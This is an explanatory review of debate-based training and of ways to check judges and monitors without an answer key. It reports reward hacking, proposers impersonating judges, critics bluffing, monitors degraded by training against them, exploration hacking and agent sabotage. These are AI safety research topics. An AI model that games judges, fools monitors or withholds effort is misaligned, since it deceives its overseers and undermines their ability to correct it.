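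Zhou explains the shared errors with a simple model. Wrong answers vary in plausibility, and every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible one. Suppose half the wrong answers look implausible and half look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the first half and 80% of the second. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time (0.5³), but they do so about 26% of the time because they tend to be fooled by the same half. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 51%.

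Zhou proves that under this model the problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority and unanimous votes are both rules of this kind. Zhou assumes that plausibility drives all the judges, so the result doesn't apply to a judge that works out the answer independently.

When two judges agree, their verdict may be more reliable if they reject an answer than if they accept it. Among the strongest judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, false rejections stayed below 5% whenever the judge could read the debaters' arguments, and most errors came from accepting wrong answers. Two such judges that accept the same answer could easily both be making that mistake. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, and in the Qwen debates a trained critic caused many false rejections.

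### Reward on new questions

Developers commonly hold back some questions from training and compare the reward on them with the reward on training questions. The larger the gap, the more likely it is that the model has memorised its training questions rather than learned something general. The comparison needs no answer key because the judge can grade both sets.

In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, the gap was much larger with answer-key reward than with judge-only training or debate. A developer who treated a small gap as a good sign would have worried most about the answer-key run, which produced the most accurate proposer. The same developer would have accepted both debate and judge-only training, even though accuracy collapsed under judge-only training.

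Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest that tricks for convincing a judge carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. They warn that even a few training questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour widely. They are still investigating the cause.

A large gap would still be informative in a run with a judge, because it would mean the model had learned answers that the judge favors on particular questions.

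### Detectors and predictors

Some researchers have built tools to detect or predict reward hacking. None of the three below involves a critic, so they may work differently in debate.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RHDA, a system that estimates when reward hacking began from the prompts, the model's outputs, the visible scores and the rubrics (the lists of criteria that the judge applies). It has no access to the hidden information that researchers use to establish the true starting point. In six controlled runs on instruction following and health questions, RHDA dated the start more accurately than general-purpose coding agents. Those agents often detected the hacking but dated it too early, after reacting to surface cues, or too late, when it was already widespread.

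A developer could run a detector like this without an answer key. But to measure its accuracy, the researchers needed runs in which they already knew when the hacking had started, and a detector that works on those runs might miss a kind of hacking that nobody anticipated.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which weakness in a judge a model will exploit first. They studied 14 known types of answer that contain no solution but that some judges accept anyway. For each type, they estimated how often the model writes it before training and how often the judge accepts it, then multiplied the two. They call the result exposure. With 256 answers per training step,

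accepted answers of that type per step = 256 × (share of the model's answers) × (share the judge accepts)

If one type makes up 4% of the model's answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, while another makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the first would earn about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 2.3. The model should therefore exploit the first type sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second. Predicting by rewards per step was right in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while picking the type that the judge accepted most often was right in only six.

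Part of this audit needs no answer key, since an answer that contains no solution is wrong whatever the right answer is. Lyu and colleagues tested the judges on 471 problems and measured the model's habits on 4,000 sampled answers, which rules could sort automatically. But their judges compared each answer with a reference answer, which a debate judge doesn't have. The researchers also used known answers to divide the problems by difficulty and to confirm that exploitation had occurred.

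The method covers only weaknesses that someone has already listed. It would not flag a plausible solution with an arithmetic mistake, the kind Zhou's model learned to write. The evidence comes from one small model, which on its own wrote the 14 types only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group of eight, so a reward counts for more when few answers earn one. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

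√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

which is about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts two thirds. The acceptance rate is available without a key, so a low one can serve as a warning that any trick that works will pay well. In debate, a critic lowers the acceptance rate. If the same algorithm set the rewards, a trick that got past both the critic and the judge would be reinforced more strongly.

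In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors that check a model's answers during training and penalise suspicious ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming, medical questions and short biographies, leaving a loophole in the reward for each. Some monitors were language models that read the answers, and others were probes, small classifiers that read the trained model's internal activity. With the simplest monitors on the programming task, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

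| Tool | What it reads | Where known answers or labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA | Prompts, outputs, visible scores, rubrics | Testing the detector on runs with a known starting point |
| Exposure score | Judge's verdicts on 14 types of empty answer; sampled model answers | Reference answers shown to the judge; sorting problems by difficulty; confirming exploitation |
| Wong and colleagues' main probes | Model's internal activity | Labelled examples of similar behaviour on other tasks; for two of the three tasks, labelled examples from the task itself to set the alarm threshold |
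| Wong and colleagues' language-model monitor | Model's answers | Labelled examples from the task to set the alarm threshold |

Wong and colleagues used labelled examples even for the language-model monitor, which needs no training, because they found it hard to set a sensible threshold without them. A probe trained on labelled outputs from three earlier programming runs that had gone wrong prevented reward hacking when they repeated those runs. A similar probe for debate would require runs that had already drifted and an answer key to label their answers.

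A monitor's accuracy against the true labels before training was also a poor guide to how well it would perform during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping true labels so that they were right 70% or 90% of the time. These simulated monitors worked as well as or better than real monitors that started out at least as accurate. A model can learn the mistakes that a real monitor tends to repeat, but random errors have no pattern to learn. Four language-model monitors that were about equally accurate before training also lost different amounts of accuracy once the model was learning against them.

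Monitors that the model had never trained against also lost accuracy. In three programming runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three others from different developers. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented this. Like Zhou's result, these losses suggest that a second model can lose its ability to spot errors at about the same time as the first.

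One way to set a threshold without labels from the task is to check how often the monitor raises an alarm in the first 15 to 20 steps of training. If the starting model rarely misbehaves, nearly all of those alarms are false, and a developer can adjust the threshold until they are rare enough. This doesn't work if the model already has the fault. On the medical task, Qwen3-4B sometimes agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis before any training, so some early alarms would have been correct.

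## Can a small supply of known answers replace the full key?

A developer whose training questions have no answer key can often get trusted answers to some questions. These answers may come from a neighbouring subject, from experts, from errors the developer planted, or from events that later settle a question. If the developer keeps these questions out of training and uses them only to check the results of training, they form an audit set.

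### Answerable questions alongside the run

The team that trained the Qwen debaters notes in passing that, although most training tasks would have no reference answers, a developer could periodically test the model on questions that do have them and see if the judge's verdicts were getting worse. At each checkpoint, the current model would debate these questions before the usual judge, and a program would compare the answers and verdicts with the key, without updating the weights. The developer would then know how many correct answers the judge rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts, which the developer could not learn from the reward alone.

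Auditing a model on questions with known answers works only if drift looks much the same on questions without them. Some drift probably does. In the judge-only runs of Kenton and colleagues, nearly all of the proposer's answers came to include text impersonating the judge or a critic. That trick doesn't depend on the problem, so a model that learned it on research questions would probably use it on contest mathematics too. But contest problems have no counterpart to a research plan that hides a confounding factor, so a mathematics audit would miss that kind of drift.

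Results from other areas of machine learning are mixed. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reviews studies that tested models on data unlike their training data. In some, accuracy on the new data closely followed accuracy on the familiar data. In others, the two were unrelated, or one rose as the other fell.

The model may also treat the two kinds of question differently, even without intending to deceive. The judge can often check the result of a contest problem, so a correct solution wins. On open questions the judge may be unable to check the answer, and the model then wins by sounding confident. One model can learn both habits, and the audit would detect only the habit of solving problems correctly. Audit questions that experts can answer but the judge cannot would reduce this risk.

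The trusted answers also have to be right. Elasky's team reports in *When does debate help a weak judge* that machine-generated labels were often wrong, so they dropped three datasets and corrected the labels of a fourth. Debates can help with the correction. The team used debate transcripts to find programming problems whose tests did not match the instructions.

### Expert verdicts on a sample

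Experts can check answers to the actual training questions, so the developer does not need to assume that some other set of questions resembles them. At each checkpoint, the developer draws answers at random, and the experts mark each one right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict.

The difficulty is cost. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 70% between two checkpoints, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of labelled answers needed at each checkpoint is

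n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 known answers per checkpoint. At twenty minutes per answer, two checkpoints would require over 800 hours of expert time. Detecting a ten-point fall would take only about 330 answers per checkpoint.

Testing both checkpoints on the same questions greatly reduces the number of labelled answers needed. If 10% of questions go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 460 questions are enough to detect the drop, which takes 920 labelled answers instead of 2,500. Frequent checks increase the number needed. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false alarm about 64% of the time if they were independent. A threshold strict enough to bring this back to 5% raises the number of questions needed per checkpoint, when each checkpoint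 gets different questions, from 1,250 to about 2,400.

Labelling can also stop early when the result is clear. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a program takes labelled examples one at a time and updates a running measure of evidence, called an e-process, which remains valid however often it is checked. For example, to certify that a checkpoint's accuracy is above 70%, the program could start the measure at 1, multiply it by 0.75/0.70 for each correct answer and by 0.25/0.30 for each wrong one, and stop when it reaches 20. If accuracy is 70% or lower, the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A checkpoint that is right 85% of the time would reach 20 after about 100 labels, while one that is right 75% of the time would need nearly 500.

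### Combining expert labels with model verdicts

The run also produces a judge's verdict on every answer at almost no extra cost. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains why neither source is enough alone: a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, and a large set of model verdicts gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

accuracy ≈ (share of all answers the judge accepts) + (share of labelled answers that are correct − share of labelled answers the judge accepts)

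Suppose the judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers, and experts label a random sample of 500 from the full set. The experts find 62% of the sample correct, but the judge accepted 87% of it. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 25 points too high, so the estimated share of correct answers in the full set is 85 − 25 = 60%. The experts' 62% alone would probably have been a little high, because the judge accepted a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

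The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because the formula uses the labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtracts it. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) shows this for any source of predictions. The judge's quality only affects how many labels the method saves. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb that when there are far more predictions than labels, the fraction of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between predictions and truth. When both are yes-or-no values, this correlation is the judge MCC.

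| Judge MCC at both checkpoints | Labels saved | Labels per checkpoint to detect a fall from 75% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 240 |
| 0.61 | 37% | 780 |
| 0.34 | 12% | 1,100 |
| 0 | none | 1,250 |

The saving shrinks as the judge gets worse, so it is smallest when the developer most needs the audit. In the earlier example, where the reward rose to 0.85 while accuracy fell to 60%, the MCC was 0.34. With verdicts that poor, the simple formula is slightly noisier than using the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ recovers the 12% saving by giving the verdicts a smaller weight, here about 0.47. But the developer has to estimate that weight from the same labels, which adds noise. A 2025 paper on this method, also titled *No Free Lunch* like the earlier paper on self-generated rewards, shows that PPI++ always does worse than the labels alone when the correlation is zero. Since nobody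 knows in advance how far the judge will deteriorate, it seems safest to budget for the full 1,250.

The simple formula assumes that experts label a random sample of answers, so sending them the most suspicious-looking ones would violate that assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind makes a similar assumption, though newer variants let the choice of what to label depend on earlier results.

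On some questions no single expert knows the answer, but each can rule out an option in their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses these judgements to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Suppose each question has four options and experts are equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. If they rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%, so its accuracy is about 70%. In this example, an equally precise estimate takes nearly four times as many labels as it would if experts gave the right answer. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which open-ended research questions don't have.

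### How reliable are human verdicts?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the experts are always right. If they make random mistakes, a real fall in accuracy looks smaller in their verdicts, and the number of labels needed to detect it rises steeply.

| Share of human verdicts that are right | Labels per checkpoint to detect a fall from 75% to 70% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,250 |
| 90% | 2,100 |
| 75% | 6,000 |
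| 58% | 61,000 |

The last row shows how people without expertise did in the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which also tested how well debate corrects mistaken beliefs. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. The human judges were members of the public, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. To make the models comparable, the researchers prompted them to hold correct or mistaken beliefs in similar proportions.

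| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% | 51% |

The gains for people, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were the only statistically significant changes. Among judges that started with a mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% correct to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. People who heard only one advocate did not improve (51% before, 49% after).

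The comparison favours human judges, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the percentages for this one are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The people held their own beliefs, whereas Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe and also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, instructions they acknowledge may conflict. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts verified them.

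People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Keeping only confident verdicts would therefore give an audit better labels, but for a smaller and probably easier set of questions. An audit needs people who can establish the answer without relying on the debate. If the proposer has learned arguments that fool the experts too, the experts' mistakes are no longer random, and collecting more labels will not help.

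### Planted errors

A developer can also create known answers by inserting errors into sound work, then test whether the critic and judge notice them. No expert needs to find the errors, because the developer knows where they are.

Researchers have used planted errors to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used a model to propose three types of error: numbers that disagree, conclusions that contradict the results, and descriptions that do not match their figures. The researchers then checked that reviewers could in principle detect them. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to write errors that undermined the main claims of 623 papers. Each error had to be a basic conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and could be detected from the text alone.

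Planted errors can easily be too simple. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Current models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as altering it. In other tests, reviewers missed most of the errors. The best AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned the planted error in only 27% of 115 papers. Sometimes it had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

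The developer has to test the critic on the unaltered solutions as well as those with planted errors, because a critic that flags every solution would also detect every planted error. In this invented example, there are 200 solutions, each in both versions.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Altered solutions rejected | 140 of 200 (70%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Sound solutions accepted | 180 of 200 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
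| Gap between acceptance of sound and altered solutions | 60 points | 25 points |

Detection improves, but the judge becomes much less able to tell sound work from flawed work. Testing only the altered versions would make this look like progress.

A fixed set of planted errors also can't reveal tricks that the proposer learns during training. The judge never changes, so if the altered solutions stay the same too, only a change in the critic can affect the results. Judge-only training has no critic, so the results would be the same at the start and end of the run, apart from random variation, however many tricks the proposer had learned. To detect those tricks, the developer would have to ask the current proposer to write up each flawed solution in its own way. Even then, an inserted error may be easier to spot than one that survived training because the judge kept missing it, like the errors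 that Zhou's model learned to make.

### Answers that arrive later

Two debaters can argue over a question that has no answer yet but will have one, such as whether a new drug will win approval by the end of the year. The judge's verdict sets the reward immediately, and researchers can score the forecast once the outcome is known. Recording the outcome takes no special expertise, and the models cannot have memorised it.

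A two-week training run cannot pause for six months to wait for answers, although the developer could save its checkpoints and score them later, before deciding which to use. It is quicker to use events that took place after the models' training data ends. The developer already knows the outcomes of these events, and the models won't know them as long as they have no search tool that would reveal them.

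Outcomes also depend partly on chance. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. The overconfident forecast is worse on average, but on a single question it scores better 70% of the time, whenever the event happens. Detecting the difference with the same 80% chance as before would take about 165 such questions, and more if one election or court ruling settled several of them.

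This kind of audit could reveal overconfidence, which a judge that rewards a confident tone would encourage. If the model began to give bad explanations but its forecasts remained good, the audit would not detect the change. The debate training runs described earlier used only questions whose answers were already known, so they provide no evidence on how well forecasts would work as a check.

### A test before training

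Elasky and colleagues suggest using known answers before training to check whether debate is likely to help a particular judge. They compared debate with a format in which the proposer defends its answer alone, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The stronger model wrote one answer per question, which they reused in every format so that only the arguments differed. The critic could agree with the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

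| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Critic classifies better than the judge alone? | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | Yes | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | Yes | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | Yes | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 68% and 59% | No | +1.4 (could be chance) |
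| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | Barely | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The debater solved problems better than the judge in all five pairs, so that advantage did not predict where debate would help. Debate's benefit depended on whether the critic classified answers better than the judge and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, and in 31% when it also heard a critic.

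The size of debate's advantage depends on details that a developer might change later. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the advantage fell from 14 points to 3.3, because the larger judge was much better on its own. With the original judge, a simpler prompt cut the advantage to 7.3 points.

A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* correctly objected that macro-F1 favours judges that give a balanced mix of verdicts. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of answers at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. The team recalculated the results with Youden's J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, which is zero for any random judge. Debate still had an advantage in every case where the team had originally reported one.

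Measuring the critic's advantage requires an answer key, but a small one can be enough because the effects can be large. The 120 puzzles were enough to detect gains of 14 and 16 points. To find out whether the judge checks claims, someone mainly needs to read its replies.

The harder problem is that the result may apply only to the subject tested. The updated study added mathematics, where the gpt-oss pair gained 5.0 points of accuracy. The same pair gained only 1.3 points on programming, which may have been chance. Elasky and colleagues advise testing on the questions where debate will be used, so a developer in a subject with no answer key would need expert labels for the test.

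The test also measures the models only as they are before training. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from frozen critics but a clear benefit from a critic that learned, so a poor result at the start does not rule out successful training. Training may still fail after a good result, since a capable critic can learn to bluff.

### A rehearsal with a sealed key

Any of these checks might fail unnoticed in a subject that has no answer key. One way to find out beforehand is to rehearse in a subject that has one, using the stricter experiment described earlier. Someone outside the team keeps the reference answers, and the team receives only the questions. The team runs the whole project as if no answers existed, choosing the protocol, the prompts, the word limits and the stopping point using win rates, matches between checkpoints, or a small audit set from another subject. The outsider opens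 the key only after the team has committed to one checkpoint and written down how accurate it expects that checkpoint to be.

Suppose the chosen checkpoint answers 73% of questions correctly, the best checkpoint in the run answers 75%, and the team had predicted 80%. Stopping without a key lost two points of accuracy. The team's prediction was seven points too high, so its signals were too optimistic, even though the run went fairly well. A judge-only run under the same rules would show whether debate helped enough to justify the extra effort.

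The team has to leave the answer key unused until the end, because each time it checks the key, it can let the scores guide its choices. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 75%, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points. If a team scored ten equally good protocols and kept the one with the highest score, that score would be about two points too high, assuming independent errors. Debate beat judge-only training by about the same margin in the main runs of Kenton and colleagues.

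None of the debate experiments described so far was a rehearsal of this kind, because the researchers used the key along the way. A smaller example from outside debate is *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), where the researchers had no suitable hard questions for choosing the settings of a method that estimates a model's uncertainty. They instead chose the settings that gave the widest spread of predictions on easy questions, and found that this spread correlated well with performance.

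One successful rehearsal would be weak evidence about the next subject. Even ten successes in ten subjects would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. That figure also assumes the ten were a random sample of the subjects where people want to use debate. They could not be, because a rehearsal is possible only in subjects that have an answer key.

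## Does the theory of debate make checking unnecessary?

The program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without being given a list of the best moves. Irving and colleagues use it as a model for debate. A person who sees one of its moves may not know whether the move is good, but two copies of the program can play on until the game ends and even a novice can count the score.

If debate worked the same way, the honest side would win whenever both sides played as well as they could. A developer would only have to train both sides to play that well, and could then trust the answers without an answer key, just as training a Go program doesn't require a list of the best moves. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind, but each depends on assumptions about the judge and the debaters.

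### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate their guarantee by counting prime numbers. Alice says how many primes are in a range too large for the judge to go through, and how many are in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

There are six primes between 1 and 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven.

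| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven primes in 1–16 | Four in 1–8, three in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | Three primes in 9–16 | One in 9–12, two in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | Two primes in 13–16 | One in 13–14, one in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | One prime in 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of numbers adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

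Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. A polynomial-time judge can take a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a 100-bit question, a judge whose steps grow with the square of the length takes 10,000 steps, while trying every 100-bit string would take more than 10³⁰. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it runs. Counting primes is in PSPACE because the computer can test one number at a time and remember only the running total.

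Let *H*(*q*, *x*) be the judge's yes-or-no verdict on question *q* after reading a statement *x*. With one model and no opponent, the result is yes if the model can find any *x* that the judge accepts. This covers the class NP, questions where the judge can check a proposed solution directly. With an opponent who replies *y*, the result is

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that some statement *x* survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer, if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question. They call these results analogies and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

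### What the guarantee assumes

No answer key appears anywhere in this argument, but it has three premises:

- The judge is right about the final claims.
- The debaters are close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that both sides are honest in every equilibrium and that self-play can find one.
- A debater facing a false argument can find the flaw, however many steps the argument has.

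In the prime-counting game, one mistake by the judge can make the wrong answer win. Suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime and makes no other mistake. Alice can now win by saying there are seven primes, because Bob cannot lead the debate to any claim that the judge will reject. If she says six, the correct total, Bob disputes the half containing 15 each time, and the judge decides for him. Best play by both sides therefore always gives the wrong total, even though the judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers. A developer without an answer key would see two debaters who had stopped finding improvements, as in an honest equilibrium.

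### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments with human debaters and judges that cast doubt on the debaters' ability to find flaws. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long, has any prime factors smaller than itself. Fast tests show that it does, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that there is no such factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number, so she has to guess at each split. If only one branch contains the error at every split, a debater who guesses for 20 rounds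 will reach it in about one debate in a million.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They are more worried by debates about physics problems, in which the dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that was probably true if the overall answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. The debater would assume the subclaim, use it to support the answer, and repeat. Even this debater doesn't know which subclaims are false, so questioning them may reveal nothing.

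Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. They may also be long, and a few errors could bring them down. Every step the judge checks is right in the honest argument, and almost every step is right in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of two honest arguments about physics, and there were already about 30 steps. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

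A judge who trusts long arguments will therefore reward obfuscation, and one who distrusts them will punish honest answers to complicated questions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if the debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. They also pointed out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they could not write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

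### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which is partly why it doesn't address this problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the task. For example, a model could draft a long contract, and a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

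In return, the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step, given enough time. A dishonest debater can no longer hide an error in an unwritten step, so the opponent can find it by reading and point the judge to it. This requirement excludes the cases Barnes and Christiano had in mind, where a model has learned something from experience but has no such argument for it.

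The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle that the debaters and judge can consult but not look inside. In one version it always gives the same response to the same question, and in another its responses vary at random. In both versions the oracle's responses define what counts as correct, so the theorems guarantee the result that extensive human reflection would reach. That result may be wrong if people are consistently mistaken about some of the steps.

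Later work reduces the human effort further. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of bits of the debate a judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, that logarithm is about 20. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent. These savings are useful, but when a judge reads less, the result depends more on each part the judge does read.

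### Asking for probabilities

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge can follow a single line of argument instead of checking a huge tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to keep this advantage without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A human judges the last claim.

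Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. She is probably right, because nine of the ten are true, but her reward is proportional to Bob's error, which is only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. In the older kind of debate, she would have won outright nine times in ten.

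This works against Alice when she is honest but her argument is fragile. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps to be right and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. If a different step failed each time, the conclusion would always be false, so Bob can doubt each step only slightly and still be certain that the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some number ρ. In their example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

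If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each step, and suggest handling them separately with proof-checking software. Kenton and colleagues' training problems were mathematical, so their results provide little evidence about the kind of question this protocol suits best.

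The theorem also gives the best available reply to the objection that reward reveals nothing about accuracy. With *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. If Alice is right on a share *a* of questions, a good enough Bob can hold her payoff to at most *a*/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small margin η. Rearranging gives a lower limit on accuracy:

*a* ≥ ρ^(*d*+1) × (payoff − η)

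Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a developer can tell from the payoff whether training has succeeded. For example, with ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. If the developer observes a payoff of 0.014 and η is 0.001, Alice must be right at least 83% of the time.

But the limit applies only if Bob plays nearly as well as the theorem proves he can. A weak Bob gives bad estimates, and Alice can exploit them while giving wrong answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists by starting from uniform guesses and repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. Training would have to produce a similar Bob without that answer key.

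Another difficulty is that the computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so arguments can't branch very widely.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later joined as authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026. A developer who relies on a theorem instead of an answer key still relies on someone having checked the theorem.

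### Turning the premises into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, planned the case around prover-estimator debate.

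Since the agent's answers cannot be checked against known ones, the theory compares debate with an imaginary process called M. M would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge to rule on each line of argument. With ten options at each of five steps, that would take 100,000 rulings for one question. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

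| Claim in the safety case | Proposed evidence | Known answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Proof that efficient players exist, diminishing returns from training, evidence that the models are not avoiding good strategies | No |
| At equilibrium, nearly all answers are correct | Proof that debate approximates M, tests of human judges, evidence that small changes do not alter M's answers | Yes, to test the judges |
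| Errors stay rare after deployment | Continued debate training | No new ones, but the same judge has to be reliable |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Security and limits on what the agent can do | No |

Two parts have no adequate evidence yet. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They suggest freezing Alice, training Bob further, and seeing whether Alice's reward falls. A developer could do this without an answer key, but a fall would be hard to interpret, since Bob may have learned either to find errors or to invent them. They also leave the evidence for M's stability blank. They don't think anyone could currently make a strong case from the sketch.

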